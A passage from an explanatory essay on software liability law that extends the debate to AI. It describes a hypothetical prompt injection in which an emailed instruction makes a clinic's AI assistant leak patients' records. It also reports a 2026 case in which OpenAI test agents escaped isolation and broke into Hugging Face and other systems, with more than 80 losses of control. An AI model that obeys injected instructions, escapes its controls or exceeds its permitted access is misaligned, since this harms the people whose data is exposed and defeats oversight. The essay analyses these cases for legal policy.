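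Small vendors worry about cost. One of DFRLab's design options is a rule that applies only to sellers above a certain size. This would protect start-ups, but the freight company would have no claim if it had bought its program from one. Dempsey responds to the worry about cost by arguing that a clear standard saves money that would otherwise go to lawyers. This is convincing for the floor, since removing a default password or updating Log4j is usually cheap. It is less convincing for design-defect cases, which need expert witnesses whatever the size of the defendant.

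Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that people would exploit an ambiguous law for money. R Street's *Software liability* quotes him as saying that such a law could set companies up "for failure". Dempsey shared some of this concern, so he would allow suits only when an attacker has used a flaw and caused damage. Some members of his informal working group had wanted vendors to be liable for any flaw. Under his rule, a customer that found the old version of Log4j in its software before anyone attacked could demand an update but not damages.

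Dempsey's limit doesn't determine how much a vendor should pay once someone has been harmed. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, pointed out that most proposals focus on the standard of care and neglect what happens after a vendor is found liable. A vendor with ten thousand customers could face ten thousand claims over one outdated component, such as Log4j.

Some of the experts Lostri and Sherman interviewed worried that regulators tend to treat compliance as a checklist. Dempsey had the same complaint about rules that require companies to have plans and procedures. A floor based on the product avoids much of this problem, because it tests whether the program contains the old Log4j. Under Dempsey's safe harbor, though, a vendor could still run every required test and ignore the results, so the rule would need to specify what a vendor must do with them.

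The attacker is the direct cause of the harm, but Schneier argued in 2003 that no one party should carry all of the liability, whether the attacker, the vendor or the owner of the network. At present, he wrote, the owner bears the whole cost. He repeated the passage when he discussed Dempsey's paper. Courts already divide responsibility for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and road designers. If the vendor had sent the freight company a corrected version and the company had left it uninstalled for six months, a court could reduce the award. Such questions may merit a trial in each case, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

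### Who answers for open-source code

In the Log4j example, nobody has yet asked the volunteers to pay. Lostri discussed the volunteers' situation in September 2024 with John Speed Meyers and Paul Gibert of Chainguard, a software security company. Meyers said industry research often estimates that 80 percent of a modern application is open source, and he thought the true figure was higher for small programs.

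A carmaker that buys faulty tyres can hold the tyre company responsible under their contract, but a vendor that downloads Log4j has no such recourse, because open-source licences offer the code "as is" and disclaim liability. The vendor in the example would therefore have to pay the freight company and couldn't recover the money from the volunteers. This was the intended result under the 2023 strategy, and it makes sense here, since the volunteers had fixed the flaw and the vendor had kept using the old code. Meyers wondered whether the real problem with Log4j was the flaw at all, or that companies could keep shipping vulnerable versions without consequences.

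Lostri summarised the administration's case for liability in similar terms, saying that a company would have to answer for the outcome because it "should have known better, to put it very plainly". She added "if it ever happens". A month earlier, she had told Pell that researchers still needed to ask whether security by design is the right framing for software that no corporate vendor controls.

Supporters hope that companies liable for open-source components would start paying to maintain them. Meyers told Lostri and Gibert that he could imagine companies instead moving to a small set of well-maintained projects, a "walled garden", and putting most of their money there. Customers of those companies would probably be safer, but thousands of other projects could be left with fewer users and no more funding than before. No one in the interview had evidence about which would happen.

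Gibert said that a company can't easily check whether an open-source project meets any security standard. Meyers replied that tools for this exist, including a scoring system from the Open Source Security Foundation, but that few buyers care enough to demand them. He thought the lack of liability was part of the reason. For Log4j, at least, a vendor would only need to know which version it was shipping, which a software bill of materials would list.

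Malicious code is a harder case. In the XZ Utils incident, someone hid a back door in a component used by much of the internet, and a developer happened to notice it early. Meyers asked whether someone who plants such code should escape responsibility by attaching an "as is" licence. He and Gibert thought existing computer crime law might apply but knew of no case that tested it.

### What became of the proposal

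Congress has not passed a law making software vendors liable for insecure products. In a February 2025 article, Dempsey argued for one on conservative grounds, though he conceded that Biden's call for such a law would normally be presumed dead under Donald Trump. He wrote that the government was spending $5 billion to replace Chinese equipment in American telephone networks, yet the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon seemed to have got in through weaknesses in Western products and the carriers' own practices. He added that insecure software wasted public money. He answered the usual argument about innovation by saying that vendors who still relied on half-century-old programming languages were the ones refusing to innovate.

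He suggested starting with software the government buys, which would not need a new liability statute. Vendors would attest that their products had no default passwords and no known exploited vulnerabilities, "including in open-source components". That wording would clearly cover the old Log4j, which his 2024 floor might have missed. The attestation would help a federal agency that bought the program but would not directly help the freight company.

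The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era plan for stricter security requirements on the government's software suppliers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, traces the change to a June 2025 executive order that rescinded detailed federal technology mandates.

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on March 6, mentions liability only in a promise to streamline regulation in order to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability", and bring regulators and industry closer together. It doesn't specify whose liability it means or whether that liability should increase or decrease. The context suggests a decrease, and Cybersecurity Dive reported the passage as part of a promise to ease regulation for business. Mayer Brown counts the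 attempt to shift liability to developers among the parts of the 2023 strategy that the new one abandons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the promised action plan, which might have explained the phrase, did not appear with the strategy.

Some senators have since proposed limiting the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to enforce the law against them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center opposes this plan in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. By contrast, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

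## Whether software liability is a good model for harms from AI

Lostri does not appear to have argued, in print or on a podcast, that liability for insecure software is a good model for AI. Her paper with Sherman and her remark to Pell about a presumption against liability were both about software. She has covered AI regulation as an interviewer. In October 2023 she interviewed Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri, lawyers at WilmerHale, for *Comparing Approaches to AI Regulation with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri* (Lostri, Evers and colleagues, 2023). In February 2024 she interviewed Benizri again, for *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act* (Lostri, Benizri and Patja, 2024), about how national politics had shaped the Act and whether other countries would follow it.

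Both conversations dealt with regulation. The AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. Lawfare's descriptions of the episodes don't include any view of Lostri's on who should pay for harm from AI, so the argument for extending software liability to AI comes from other people.

The case for using software liability as a model for AI is that AI systems are software, the companies that make them can reduce the risk of harm more easily than anyone else, and the market doesn't reward them enough for doing so. On this view, the law should make them pay for the harm, with a safe harbor for those that follow sound practices. Chinmayi Sharma, who with Zipursky argued for products liability for software, later co-edited Lawfare's *AI on Trial*, a series on holding the creators, deployers and users of AI responsible for harm.

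Suppose the dental clinic replaces its appointment program with an AI assistant that reads patients' emails and books their visits. A small vendor built the assistant on a model from a large AI lab. An attacker emails instructions to the assistant, which follows them and replies with other patients' records. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The clinic suffers the same losses as it did from the shared password, but the flaw is harder to define and fix.

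### How far AI is like other software

California Attorney General Rob Bonta called AI models "complex software" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. Much of the clinic's assistant is ordinary software, including a login page, a database and a connection to the email server. A default password would be as dangerous there as anywhere else.

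The model itself differs from ordinary code, which programmers write line by line. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until its output fits their examples and feedback, so no single line contains the mistake. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but they can't do this with a language model, because it takes in the vendor's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text. The lab can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions, which makes the attack succeed less often. But it can't issue a simple fix like the corrected version of Log4j, and more training may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

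Before he proposed his liability standard, Dempsey had helped write a Stanford and Georgetown report on this problem with Jonathan Spring, a cybersecurity specialist at CISA. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* cautioned that AI vulnerabilities may not fit the usual pattern of finding a flaw and patching it. Pell interviewed them for Lawfare's *Jim Dempsey and Jonathan Spring on Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, where they discussed how these vulnerabilities resemble ordinary ones and how they differ. They thought some of the difficulties might be as much social as technical, which is close to what Lostri later said about software. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told CISA that the agency's secure-by-design principles were a "tractable foundation" for traditional software but didn't cover security problems unique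 to AI.

But the clinic's vendor could have prevented the theft without fixing the model. It could have limited the assistant to the records of the patient writing to it, or required staff to approve any message with records attached. An outsider could check for either measure. A floor like Dempsey's could therefore cover what a vendor allows a model to do, even if nobody can write a rule that guarantees how the model will respond.

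Many of the harms people blame on AI don't involve an attacker. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults harmed by chatbots, with claims including wrongful death. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the lawyers alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Dempsey's proposal covers only attacks, so it would not help these plaintiffs.

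### Who could have prevented the harm

The lab trained the clinic's model, the vendor gave the assistant access to every record, and the clinic connected the assistant to its email. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that the labs building the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Here the vendor looks more responsible than the lab, because it could easily have limited the assistant's access and the lab couldn't know which records the vendor would connect.

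If the vendor had downloaded the model for free, it might have had nobody to recover its losses from, as with Log4j. But companies that give away powerful models are often much richer than Log4j's volunteers, so the reasons for sparing them from liability are weaker.

Proving who caused the harm may be difficult. *Addressing the Liability Gap in AI Accidents* (Vasudevan, 2023) argues that traditional tort law is unsuitable because AI systems are unpredictable and opaque. Lior disagrees, at least about opacity. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. The same reasoning would work for the clinic if its assistant sent one patient's records to a stranger, because that is plainly an error. It would work less well if the assistant gave a patient medical advice that was reasonable for most people but harmful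 to that patient.

Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, including that the company's conduct caused the loss.

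### Innovation and the largest risks

Lostri thought software was insecure partly because customers demand so little security. A clinic that can't judge a password system is unlikely to be better at judging a language model. The market gives even less protection to people who never bought the product, such as the patients whose records the assistant sent out.

Dean Ball is more worried about the economic effects of liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he observes that innovative industries have often had some protection from lawsuits. He cites legal waivers for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, and says software companies have relied on their contracts. He fears that tort liability could bring the growth of American software "to a dramatic halt". His examples show that protected industries can thrive,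 but not that they thrived because of the protection.

Ball strongly supports keeping the protection for traditional software. He is unsure whether it should last for AI, which is plausibly more dangerous and may soon make larger decisions on its users' behalf. So someone can favour liability for AI developers while rejecting it for software vendors, and Congress wouldn't have to settle the older debate over software liability before deciding on AI.

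Ball proposes a return to contracts, which AI systems would negotiate for each side. An AI company might promise generous compensation to a florist and much less to a hospital, where mistakes cost more. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and companies that took part would be immune from tort suits. Ball would include payments to bystanders, but they would have no say in the contract. If a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it, there may be no customer and no contract.

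Ball doesn't expect his scheme to cover catastrophes. He also doubts that liability alone gives companies much reason to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has designed a stronger form of liability to address this problem. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposes combining strict liability with compulsory insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. He would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure. After a smaller accident, a court could make the developer pay extra because the same conduct might have caused a disaster that nobody could compensate.

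American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil is asking for a big change. Ketan Ramakrishnan accepts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will largely govern the most advanced AI until legislators regulate it properly. But he thinks liability after the fact is inadequate by itself and in some ways perverse.

### What a careful developer does

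Software experts agree more on the principles of security by design than on how to apply them, and AI developers have had less time to agree on either. Kevin Frazier, who co-hosted Lostri's interview with Hoofnagle, argued that relying on tort law would be premature because the norms of AI are so new. He supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replied that the moratorium could replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

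Frazier's point is strongest against a safe harbor, because a legislature that wrote one now could protect practices that turn out not to work. The point is less persuasive against liability in general, since courts develop norms by deciding cases, and under strict liability they wouldn't need to decide what a careful lab does.

Contributors to the Lawfare series disagree about whether courts should focus on the AI product or on its builders. Catherine Sharkey of New York University considers products liability one of the most promising approaches, and *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) concentrates on defects in AI products. Bryan Choi, who had doubted that NIST could supply a quick fix for software liability, wrote the essay on negligence, which Lawfare summarises as shifting attention "from the systems to the builders".

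To prove that a chatbot had a design defect, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that a safer version was feasible at reasonable cost, perhaps by comparing the model with an earlier version or a competitor's. In a negligence case, they could use the internal warnings about GPT-4o as evidence of carelessness. But negligence liability may lead labs to avoid running tests whose results plaintiffs could later use against them.

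### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software and AI systems. According to *Legal and Accountability Voids*, claimants don't have to prove negligence, and member states must write the rules into national law by December 9, 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

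The directive protects only individuals. In *EU lobs software liability hand grenade*, Tom Uren and Patrick Gray (2024) thought the directive's limited scope made it a practical way to start changing expectations. A patient who suffers a medically recognised psychological injury could have a claim against the maker of the clinic's assistant, but neither the clinic nor the freight company could recover its business losses.

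Ball wrote that European software liability doesn't apply to AI, but this directive does. He seems to have had in mind the separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have made fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Without it, Europeans who sue an AI company for negligence will still depend on ordinary national rules of evidence.

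American judges have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a Florida teenager, a federal trial judge ruled in 2025 that product liability claims could proceed if they concerned the design of the Character.AI app rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. Other courts don't have to follow that early ruling. A court in Hangzhou, China, instead classified AI output as a service, according to *Legal and Accountability Voids*.

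The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, is still drafting its principles on civil liability for AI. Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor leading the project, told the Consumer Finance Monitor podcast in May 2026 that the aim is to work out what existing law, "properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The drafters are considering whether AI counts as a product and how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users. Geistfeld compared AI cases to those over medicines and toxic chemicals, where courts are used to weighing evidence that a product made an injury more likely. The drafters have few AI rulings to draw on.

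Proposed rules on AI liability differ widely. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make the developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that killed at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. An Illinois bill with similar thresholds would instead limit liability. It would protect developers that published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly, and OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Publishing a report is a weak condition for a safe harbor, much like the executive meetings that Dempsey criticised.

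State governments have meanwhile started to sue under existing laws. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users by November 2026.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

Bonta filed California's suit on November 16, 2026. In July, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet.

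Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and got into a nonpublic Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

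Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed or left out the safeguards it builds into its public models, tested the models in a flawed environment and didn't supervise them properly. He says it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI acknowledges that the models got past its controls. The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI should have foreseen this and done more, so it resembles a negligence case even though Bonta is suing under other laws.

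Dempsey's floor would not have covered the break-in, because it lists flaws in products that vendors sell, and OpenAI had not sold these models. Hugging Face was not suing as the buyer of a faulty product, and the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. A comparable floor for AI labs would have to regulate testing. It might forbid labs from testing a model with advanced hacking skills and reduced safeguards unless the test system had no route to the public internet and someone was ready to stop the run. Legislators would need to specify how a lab proves that isolation, because OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents.

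Written policies wouldn't be enough for a safe harbor, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own. A useful safe harbor would require outsiders to test the isolation, staff to review the logs, and the lab to record what it did after each escape. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Dempsey's safe harbor requires showing that the problem was hard to detect, which OpenAI would struggle to do if Bonta can prove there were warning signs before July.

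OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it would be only a partial defence in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not providing working radios, although most tug owners didn't. OpenAI has since tightened its isolation, internet restrictions and monitoring. California courts generally don't accept later precautions as proof of earlier negligence, but a judge might order similar measures.

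The case also fits awkwardly with proposals for strict liability. Keith Porcaro responded to the break-in with *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), and Weil has argued for a similar approach while accepting that it would significantly extend existing law. Courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting, which remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not take reasonable care, so he doesn't need strict liability.

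His claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, though the judge could count violations differently. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

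None of these penalties would go to Hugging Face. In a separate suit, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Under that law, the nonprofit must show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It argued that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny.

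Hugging Face could bring its own claim for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. It would have one advantage over the dental clinic, because it hadn't agreed to a licence covering the attack by OpenAI's agents. The economic loss rule might still bar the claim if its losses were purely financial.
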